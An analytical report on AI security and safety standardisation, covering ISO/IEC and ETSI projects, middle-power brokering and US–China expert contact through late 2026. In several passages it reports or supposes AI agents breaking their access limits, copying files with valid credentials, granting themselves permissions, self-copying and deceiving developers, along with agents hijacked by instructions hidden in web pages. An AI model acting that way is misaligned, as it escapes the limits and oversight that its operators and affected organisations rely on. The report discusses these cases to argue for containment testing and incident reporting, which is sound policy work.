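| Project | Committee | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, attacks on AI systems | SC 27 | Security |
| ISO/IEC 26160, evaluating AI functions under the Common Criteria | SC 27 | Security |
| ISO/IEC 25959, which includes attacks on deep learning | SC 27 | Security |
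| Security evaluation methods for AI agents | ITU's security study group | Security |
| ISO/IEC 22440 series, functional safety | SC 42 | Safety |
| Guidance on the risks of generative AI | SC 42 | Safety |
| AI incidents | SC 42 | Safety |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, testing generative AI | SC 42 | Safety |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications (preliminary) | SC 42 | Safety |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | SC 42 | Either |

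That makes four security projects, five safety projects and one that could be either. Adding ETSI's standard would bring the security count to five. The list probably misses more security projects than safety ones, because SC 42 has published a fuller account of its programme than SC 27 has. Counting each part of the functional safety series separately would also change the totals. Safety projects are clearly still under way, but most are at an early stage, while the security committees already have finished texts.

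### Why security standards were finished first

Security committees had a head start because SC 27 and its partners have spent decades on subjects such as access control and the evaluation of IT products, and they can extend those methods to AI. In March 2026 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026) asked for a first working draft of ISO/IEC 26160, which would enhance the Common Criteria for IT security for use in assessing AI functions. No comparable method existed for testing whether a model deceives its developers.

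However, even experienced standards bodies don't produce every security standard quickly. SC 27 took about four years to produce ISO/IEC 27090, while ETSI turned the British code into a specification in 11 weeks. ETSI had a nearly finished text from one government, whereas SC 27 had to get national bodies to agree.

Buyers also have a more direct interest in security than in safety. A hospital pays for the damage if attackers corrupt its diagnostic system, so it has a reason to ask suppliers to meet a security standard. It gains much less from knowing that the underlying model won't help a stranger make a nerve agent. DSIT said it wanted to let developers stand out from competitors by showing their commitment to security.

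The content of the standards fits this explanation. IsecT points out that ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks that worry the owner of an AI system but leaves out threats to third parties, such as the use of AI by hackers to learn new techniques. The British code lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk. There is less direct evidence of demand. In DSIT's consultation, 80 percent of respondents endorsed its plan, but they had chosen to respond, and approving of a code doesn't show that they would pay more for a product that follows it.

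Security's appeal to rival governments is the weakest of the three explanations. SC 27 began ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and DSIT consulted on its code in May 2024, more than a year before the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its institute. DSIT complained in 2024 that standards bodies were paying too little attention to baseline security for AI, so some of the growth in security standards since then may just be catch-up.

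The texts show little sign that shared language has brought rivals together. The British code builds on guidelines that agencies from 18 countries, not including China, endorsed in November 2023. None of the 21 normative references in ETSI's specification comes from a Chinese body, though they include documents from American, British, Australian and German agencies and from Google, Amazon, Cisco, Nvidia and OpenAI.

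American and Chinese developers also differ in how much they need to protect their model weights. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret and would benefit from a strong standard against theft. Chinese companies that publish their weights have no need for such protection, and DSIT acknowledges that some of the code's provisions apply less to open-source models. A standard on weight security could therefore appeal to Washington but be of little interest to Beijing.

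The evidence of common ground is better on agents. In December 2025 the ITU's security study group, in which both governments can take part, started a project on evaluating the security of AI agents and notified ETSI, ISO and IEC, the Internet Engineering Task Force and Europe's JTC 21, according to ITU's *LS/o on initiation of new work item of XSTR.sem-AIA* (2025). The group also scheduled discussions of an ITU strategy on AI security for 2026. It isn't clear from the project's title whether the text will cover agents that misbehave without an attacker.

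### Does security work crowd safety out?

Security and safety projects mostly belong to different committees, so one doesn't automatically delay the other. They do compete for some of the same people and money. Few experts know how to attack a frontier model, and those who work on standards in SC 27 have less time for SC 42. National bodies also have limited budgets. But there is no public record of a committee cancelling or postponing a safety project to make room for a security one. CEN and CENELEC froze some new AI projects in 2025, but they did so to meet the AI Act's deadlines, and cybersecurity was one of the subjects running late.

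The best evidence for displacement comes from Britain. In its consultation response, DSIT described the security code as one part of its work on AI and promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (DSIT). The code has since become a European Standard, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. Officials asked about AI risk can now point to the standard. However, the government never presented the code as a replacement for legislation, and the bill may have stalled for other reasons.

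Customers could also mistake security assurance for safety assurance. When ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, the chair of its AI security committee said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are "resilient, trustworthy, and secure by design". A buyer could reasonably take "trustworthy" to mean that somebody had checked the model for deception, which the standard doesn't require. DSIT was more careful when it called cybersecurity an essential precondition for safety, since a model can meet that precondition and still be dangerous.

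### What safety standards can borrow

Access controls are the cybersecurity measure that transfers most easily to safety. Suppose an agent needs three of a company's 40 servers. If it can reach only those three, the same limit applies to an attacker who hijacks it and to a deceptive model acting on its own. The control works even if nobody knows the agent's motives, which is useful while tests for deception are immature. It fails if the agent finds a way around the limit, as agents did in the summer of 2026, so a safety standard would also need a containment test.

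Incident handling needs more adjustment. The British code requires plans for incident management and recovery, and a company could use the same staff and reporting lines when a model disobeys. But security teams normally look for intruders, and they may notice nothing wrong if an agent copies files with its own valid credentials. The US guidance of October 2026 addressed this by defining a separate kind of incident for agents that break their limits without instruction. A safety standard could add that definition to existing procedures and leave most of them unchanged.

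Red teaming has a similar gap. Under the code, companies should use independent security testers, who already know how to plan an attack, record it and report the weakness. To test for safety, they would also have to give the model ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, and watch for actions nobody requested.

Cybersecurity and safety standards already borrow from each other. ETSI's AI security committee is preparing a technical report that applies its principles to generative AI, and the subjects include deepfakes and disinformation, which a working model can produce without any breach of its security. If ISO/IEC 26160 succeeds, its evaluation method might also be useful for safety. Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory checks a product against specific claims, and a developer could claim, for example, that its agent cannot grant itself new permissions. The laboratory could test that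 claim in the same way whether the threat came from a Chinese hacker, an American hacker or the agent itself.

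## Whether middle powers can broker common safety standards

Since the United States and China would each distrust a safety test the other had written, a third country may have to write one and get both to accept it. Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Canada have all tried to help. They are middle powers, meaning countries that can't set the rules for AI alone but have the expertise, money and diplomatic standing to influence them.

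### What a broker does

A broker can host meetings, write a first draft, supply the people who run a committee, organise joint tests and gather votes. Hosting gives the least control, because the host still has only one vote. Writing the first draft gives more control, because the drafter sets the scope.

Middle powers have more weight in ISO and IEC than in the AI industry. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. In SC 42, the United States and China each have one of the 51 votes, and the five middle powers together have five. If every member votes, a new project needs 34 votes, so the five would need 29 more.

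Middle powers also hold many of the committee's working posts. In October 2024 SC 42 re-appointed editors for 27 projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). An editor writes the draft and works in members' comments. British, Japanese, South Korean and Canadian experts took 13 of the posts, and American and Chinese experts took two each. The British and Japanese governments don't control these texts, but an editor has a lot of influence over how compromises are worded.

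The same resolutions show that a great power can't easily stop a proposal by itself. The United States objected to four of the six new projects that members wanted to ballot, one with a Chinese editor and three with Indian editors, but the committee went ahead with all four ballots. Neither the United States nor China objected to the two projects with Japanese and South Korean editors. This is weak evidence that brokers' proposals face less opposition, because the United States had objected to a South Korean project six months earlier. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, and none of the six projects was about frontier risk.

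### Singapore's testing standard

Singapore's proposal to SC 42 for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, grew out of domestic work. The country's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), had developed a testing toolkit called AI Verify, a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and a scheme for trying out AI assurance in practice. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*.

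Singapore hosted SC 42's plenary ten months later, from 20 to 24 April 2026. The ballot on the project was already over, so hosting cannot have won its approval. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) reported that more than 250 experts and more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, were expected. That attendance was not unusual, since more than 270 experts from over 40 countries were due at the Seoul plenary in April 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 40 AI Experts from Around the World Gather in Korea*.

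Hosting was more useful for reaching countries that rarely shape AI standards. IMDA and the government agency Enterprise Singapore ran a training workshop for Southeast Asian countries with ANSI, and ISO ran another for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Training is a sensible offer because governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 submissions the UN collected for its 2026 dialogue on AI. Most other groups chose safety. A government that has learned to use a standard has more reason to support the next one, though there is no sign that anyone exchanged training for votes.

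BSI's proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, combines methods from several middle powers. It cites a red-teaming guide from Japan's AI safety institute and two free testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. A British expert convenes the group drafting the text. American and Chinese members can both comment on it, and neither has to accept a method its rival wrote.

Singapore officials at the plenary also wanted members to start standards earlier because the technology changes quickly (Galvez 2026, *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework*). But two months later, their own project was still at the registration stage of the formal process.

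### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers and officials to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting Singapore Consensus, published in May, divides the research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. Participants came from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese institutions such as Tsinghua University.

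The Consensus is much more direct about frontier risk than Singapore's proposed standard. It covers the risk of losing control of an AI system and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also argues that competitors have a common interest in some safety research, as rival aircraft makers do in preventing crashes.

The Consensus is some evidence that American and Chinese experts can put the gravest dangers into a shared text. But it recommends research and places no duty on any developer, and most of its participants did not speak for a government. Researchers also give up very little by agreeing that a problem needs study. The Consensus reaches "named" on the five-level scale.

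### Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada

Britain's biggest success as a broker came at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU to sign a declaration on AI safety. The declaration lists cybersecurity, biotechnology and problems of human control among the risks of frontier AI, but it places no duties on developers.

British officials had more influence on the detail of ETSI's security standard, which was based on a British code. National standards bodies in Europe approve such standards, so neither the United States nor China had a vote. Britain's AI Security Institute works closely with its American counterpart, but their joint test of Kimi K3 was cooperation between allies more than brokerage. At the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, China signed the declaration, but Britain and the United States refused.

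South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the summit that produced the most demanding text discussed here. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. This is "process required" for the signatories, though nobody can enforce it and each company chooses its own thresholds. Most of the companies were American, and Zhipu AI was the only one from mainland China.

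The International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in December 2025 produced much less. ISO, IEC and ITU issued the Seoul Statement on its opening day, committing to consider how AI affects society, understand better how standards relate to human rights, include more kinds of participants, and help countries build expertise. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) described this as a commitment to safe AI, but the statement contains nothing about frontier risk.

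The three organisations made the commitments themselves, so no government had to approve them. That may be why they could affirm the "universality" of human rights, a word that Western governments and China might have disputed in a negotiation. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) counted about 270 participants from 49 countries, fewer than ISO had expected, but did not list the countries, so it is unclear whether American or Chinese officials took part. ANSI held its annual standards forum with South Korea in Seoul the day after the summit ended, according to ANSI's *Happening This Week* (2025). South Korea also belongs to APEC, an Asia-Pacific forum that includes both powers, and hosted APEC's conference on AI standards in August 2025 (APEC (2025)).

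Japan used its presidency of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to start the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. The G7 published a voluntary code of conduct that October, asking developers of advanced AI to assess risks including help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models. The United States took part, but China isn't a G7 member. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

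Canada contributed through committee work, which is easy to overlook. Paul Cotton, a Canadian, led SC 42's working group on foundational standards from its creation until the end of 2024. The group wrote ISO/IEC 42001 in a committee that included American and Chinese experts. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only text in the table that companies can be certified against.

| Broker | Text | American and Chinese participation | Frontier risk |
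|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | ISO/IEC 42119-8 (in draft) | Both, through SC 42 | Misuse named only in general terms |
| Singapore | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Researchers from both | Named |
| Britain | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both governments | Named |
| Britain | ETSI EN 304 223, 2025 | No vote for either country | Named at most |
| Britain and South Korea | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Companies from both | Process required, for signatories |
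| South Korea | Seoul Statement, 2025 | Unclear | Absent |
| Japan | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | United States only | Named |
| Canada | ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Both, through SC 42 | Absent by name |

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A broker that depends on one side may struggle to look neutral. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026. On 15 November 2026 Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not Canada, were among nine countries that joined the United States in signing a further declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

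Pax Silica has no rules on safety standards, and signing it doesn't stop a country from hosting Chinese experts. The bigger problem is access to American frontier models. After the US government held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using such models, according to Tanner and colleagues. A country worried about losing access might hesitate to propose a clause that Washington disliked. There is no documented case of this, though a country that avoided the subject would leave no record.

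China has offered governments another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It had 29 founding members in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam and Brunei (Fudan University, 2026). Speakers at the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought the launch was more about appearances than commitments.

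CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists safe and fair AI among the organisation's stated aims, but the organisation has published no standards. It could still make Singapore's work harder, because Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei, neighbours whose support Singapore would naturally seek, have all signed. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. Singapore is offering the same kind of help, often with American partners.

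But governments can join both groups, as Kazakhstan has. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) found that scientific ties are mixed too, based on nearly two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. The study counted the papers that researchers in each pair of countries wrote together and how often they cited each other, then compared these counts with what would be expected if each country had kept its total but chosen its partners at random.

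Between 2000 and 2021, the United States and China fell further below the expected level of co-authorship. Britain moved closer to the United States and away from China, while Singapore and South Korea moved closer to China and away from the United States. Canada and Japan moved closer to both. On this measure Canada and Japan look like the best-placed brokers, but Japan's main initiative excludes China. The data end before the American chip controls of October 2022, and writing papers together is different from agreeing on a safety standard.

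### More safety content, or only a common method?

When both great powers take part, the formal standards that middle powers broker have made more progress on methods than on safety duties. Singapore's ISO/IEC 42119-8 should still be an improvement, because it would address the particular problems of scoring a chatbot's open-ended answers, while SC 42's existing texts on testing give only high-level guidance for any kind of AI. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore say it will make results easier to reproduce and compare, but that seems optimistic while the text lets each team decide how many prompts to try.

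The two powers are not solely responsible for the brokers' caution. The Hiroshima code lists more frontier risks than Singapore's proposal, and China's absence may have helped. But ETSI's standard barely covers those risks, and China had no vote on it either. The companies that signed the 2024 commitments, including a Chinese developer, accepted a stronger duty, probably because they kept control of the thresholds.

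Washington's position also favours texts about method. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A voluntary test method isn't regulation, so American experts could support one without contradicting him. They would find it much harder to support an international limit on what a model may do.

Middle powers could still work on testing methods that address the gravest risks more directly. A containment test for agents would probably need a new project, separate from Singapore's. Institutes in Singapore, Japan and Britain could try such a test on one American and one Chinese open-weight model before proposing it. They could also invite American and Chinese laboratories to run the test, and have each submit its results before seeing anyone else's. No middle power has yet announced a trial of this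 kind that includes China.

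## Whether standards work still keeps American and Chinese experts in contact

Without a middle power to organise a joint trial, American and Chinese experts would have to work out a containment test with each other, which they could still do in standards committees. These committees kept meeting through more than two years in which the two governments held no official talks on AI, and US export rules let engineers speak more freely inside a standards project than outside one. It is less clear whether anything they say there influences the clauses that matter for frontier risk.

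### What contact could achieve

Much of the benefit would come from agreeing on definitions. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each run an agent 300 times, and in each the agent breaks its limits 12 times, seven of them because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page. The US guidance of October 2026 leaves out hijacked agents, so the American laboratory would report five control incidents, or 1.7 percent. A Chinese laboratory that counted every breach would report 12, or 4 percent. Officials comparing the two figures might suspect each other of cheating, but the testers would clear up the difference in an afternoon's conversation.

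Experts need longer contact to develop comparable tests, because laboratories have to agree on test conditions as well as terms. A format for reporting incidents is easier to agree on. A one-page form could record which model acted, which systems it entered, whether anyone had told it to do so, and whether it was still running.

Personal acquaintance is harder to measure. An engineer who has spent three years revising a document with a counterpart in Beijing knows whom to ask when a result looks odd. Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments should care about such contact because, if an AI system accidentally causes a cyber incident, the other side may take it for a deliberate attack and have little time or information to find out otherwise.

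Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks the two countries could converge on evaluation methods, testing before release, incident reporting and risk classification. She suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly. She thinks the obstacles are more political than technical, since expert groups already discuss many of these problems. Her centre takes part in such exchanges and stands to gain from more of them, but Chinese and Western scientists have already signed a good deal together, which is consistent with her view.

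### Where the experts meet

| Channel | Who takes part | What they can exchange | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 and SC 27 | National bodies of both countries | Definitions and methods meant for publication | Years from proposal to text |
| ITU-T | Both governments, and companies | Security methods, including a project on agents | Governments can turn technical questions into political ones |
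| Unofficial expert dialogues | Scientists and former officials | Frank disagreement, joint statements | Nobody can commit a government |
| Network of AI safety institutes | The United States and allies, without China | Joint tests | China's absence |
| Official AI dialogue | Both governments | Incident alerts and, perhaps, testing practice | Few published details |

Most regular contact happens in SC 42's working groups, and some of it concerns subjects close to frontier risk. An American who wants to strengthen the guidance on generative AI risks has to send comments to a project whose proposed leader works for Alibaba. Chinese experts can likewise comment on texts that American experts edit. The attendance lists are not public, so outsiders can't tell how many participants have ever tested a frontier model.

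Officials as well as engineers can meet in ITU-T. Its security study group, which began the project on evaluating agents in December 2025, would be a reasonable place to compare how each country defines an agent's permissions. But governments have often fought there over who should control networks.

The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in 2023. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines", including AI that copies itself without human approval or helps people make weapons of mass destruction. A standards committee could hardly have agreed on that wording so quickly. But the statement is not binding, and it reaches only "named" on the five-level scale.

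Xiao says direct meetings are becoming rarer. She wants online platforms and venues in third countries where researchers can compare methods without fearing that attendance will harm their employers or make their next visa harder to get.

### China's association and Fort's three models

The United States and nine other members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Three months later, around the Paris summit, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes.

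The association is a network of existing organisations, not a new government laboratory. Its members include Tsinghua University, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Several of them test models themselves. The association itself has mostly represented China abroad, so a foreign institute that wanted to repeat a Chinese test would probably have to approach the member that ran it.

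Kristina Fort's 2024 paper on safety institutes and standards, written before either body existed, weighed three possible memberships. Events since then have most closely followed her first model, a group of countries that signed the Seoul Declaration. The network's members trust one another enough to run joint tests and share unfinished methods, which is the main advantage of a small group. The disadvantage is that China sees a method only after the allies have largely settled it.

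Nobody has built the second model, in which the United States and other signatories work with China. A joint project would fit poorly with CAISI's task of evaluating "adversary AI systems". The third model, open to all countries, exists only in part. SC 42 has broad membership but few government testers, and the World AI Cooperation Organization does not include the United States.

The choice between the models matters less than Fort's comparison might suggest, because methods can move from one group to another, as the allies' methods did through Singapore's proposal to SC 42. Chinese methods can move too, if the Chinese academy offers its safety benchmark to SC 42 or ITU-T.

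### What US export rules allow

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies need a licence to send it most technology that falls under US export rules. Explaining an unpublished method to a Huawei engineer can count as sending technology. IEEE told its journal editors that month to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers, then withdrew the instruction within days, after the department clarified the rules. American companies also held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended, which left Huawei with more influence over the drafts.

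The department responded in June 2020 by letting companies release some technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the permission to every organisation on the list. The extension matters for AI because the list also includes SenseTime, Zhipu AI and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the Chinese association.

The permission covers only less sensitive technology and some encryption, and the participants must intend to publish the resulting standard. An American engineer could therefore explain to a Huawei colleague in SC 42 how to build an isolated test environment and how many test runs to make, but she could not share a laboratory protocol that the US controls because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

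An expert who can explain unpublished work to a standards committee without a licence might need one to give the same explanation over a private dinner, with no standard planned. Committees therefore have a legal advantage over other forms of contact. That advantage depends on an intention to publish, so it does not cover the most sensitive tests, which nobody intends to publish.

China's rules may discourage travel as well. Sky News Arabia reported that three US government departments issued an alert shortly before the December summit about new Chinese regulations. The alert said the regulations could restrict some managers and employees of companies that comply with US sanctions or check their supply chains from entering or leaving China. China's commerce ministry rejected the alert, but a company lawyer might still advise an engineer to join the next working-group meeting in China by video.

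### The governments' own talks in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal gangs.

The AI talks began on 20 September in New York, as part of trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on them. Four days later China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither lead negotiator is responsible for testing AI models.

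Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments put two results in writing: a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. For the date of the next session, the White House wrote "by November" and Beijing wrote "in November". The White House also wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

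The two governments had a small dispute even over the name. The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry kept its own term and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) judged in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump also limited what the talks could cover. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

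Bessent came closest to the subject of standards on 10 November, when he said in prepared remarks that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. In September, Xiao had advised both governments to avoid taking such measures just before a dialogue.

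At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation, but the article describes no specific safety mechanism.

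The American side made larger claims afterwards. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The same day Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". This might be compatible with rejecting global rules if he meant that each country would write its own, but he didn't explain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement.

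| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing |
| Exchange of practices for testing before release | Bessent's stated expectation |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | Trump's remarks to journalists |

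The next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. No public account of it had appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the two sides met or discussed testing. Trump and Xi were to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Three days before the planned session, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than Bessent's exchange of practices, because two governments can describe their tests to each other without requiring anyone to run them. Developers' duties are the second and most neglected step in the standards that both countries have helped write.

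### What an incident alert would need

The two governments have published little about how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

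Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a hospital's network without changing anything would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

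Triolo added that each government would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. Current rules could leave a long gap between when each side learns of an incident. If an American company's agents entered a Chinese power company's servers during a test, the Chinese operator would have to report a serious breach within four hours, so Beijing could know about it the same morning. The American company might not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates its discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

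California would then give the company up to 15 days to report the break-in, if it counted as a critical safety incident, and the report would go to a state office rather than to Washington. Beijing could spend three weeks investigating an apparent American cyberattack before anyone in the US government had a duty to find out that it was an accident. A hotline would help little if the official answering it did not know about the accident.

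Standards committees could help the American and Chinese governments communicate about AI incidents. SC 42 has a project on the subject, and agreeing on which facts to report would not require revealing secrets. The committee couldn't decide when one government should contact the other, but it could give both the same terms to use.

### Contact when diplomacy stops

Defenders of the committees argue that they keep experts talking when governments don't. The meeting record supports this. Between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the New York talks of September 2026, SC 42 held four plenaries, from its 14th in October 2024 to its 17th in Singapore. During those 28 months the American government changed hands, Trump and Xi fought a trade war, and Washington put more Chinese AI organisations on the Entity List. The committee kept meeting about every six months because its members had set the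 dates in advance and no leader had to approve each meeting.

The contact was sometimes contentious, but it survived at least one dispute, as diplomats hope such channels will. At the first of those plenaries, the United States objected to a project with a Chinese editor, lost the argument, and kept working in the same committee.

The opposing view is that committees are too slow, too public and too commercial for sensitive tests. The October guidance on control incidents came out about three months after the Hugging Face attack, far sooner than an SC 42 project could finish. Committee drafts circulate in dozens of countries, so they are unsuitable for secret material. A company that has just had an incident has little reason to describe it to competitors on the same committee.

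These objections are strong for weapons questions and information about live attacks, but weak for definitions, reporting formats and containment methods, which experts can discuss openly and which change more slowly than models do. The official dialogue is better suited to those first two subjects because its members can speak in private and act on what they hear, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

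Neither channel has quite the right people. Xiao describes a gap between expertise, which is mostly in companies and universities, and authority, which belongs to governments. Testers from CAISI and from the Chinese association's members could fill that gap if both governments sent them to the dialogue as a working group. They could agree on methods in private and take the parts that can be published to SC 42.

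### A safety text that contact changed

Cryptography offers a clear case of experts changing a security text by questioning its authors in person. The US National Security Agency asked an ISO and IEC committee to approve two encryption methods, Simon and Speck. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel suspected the agency of promoting methods it knew how to break. The agency withdrew the weaker versions to win support, but the committee dropped the proposal in 2018. The most prominent objectors came from allied countries rather than China.

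The nearest case for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which China adopted as a national standard in 2024. Chinese organisations seeking certification must now consider how people might misuse their systems, under the same clause as American or German organisations. But no public record shows that an American on the committee persuaded a Chinese colleague to accept that clause, or vice versa.

China's largest recent change on frontier risk, in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, seems to have come from reading publicly available industry reports. Publishing a detailed account of an incident may do more for a rival's safety rules than years of shared meetings, at least when those rules only warn of a risk. Publication is less useful for writing tests, because a published account rarely includes enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

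The Alibaba-led guidance on generative AI risks is the best place to look for a firmer example. The committee's comment records would show whether an American comment turned the proposal's mention of weapons into a recommended assessment, or whether a Chinese editor defended such an assessment against objections.
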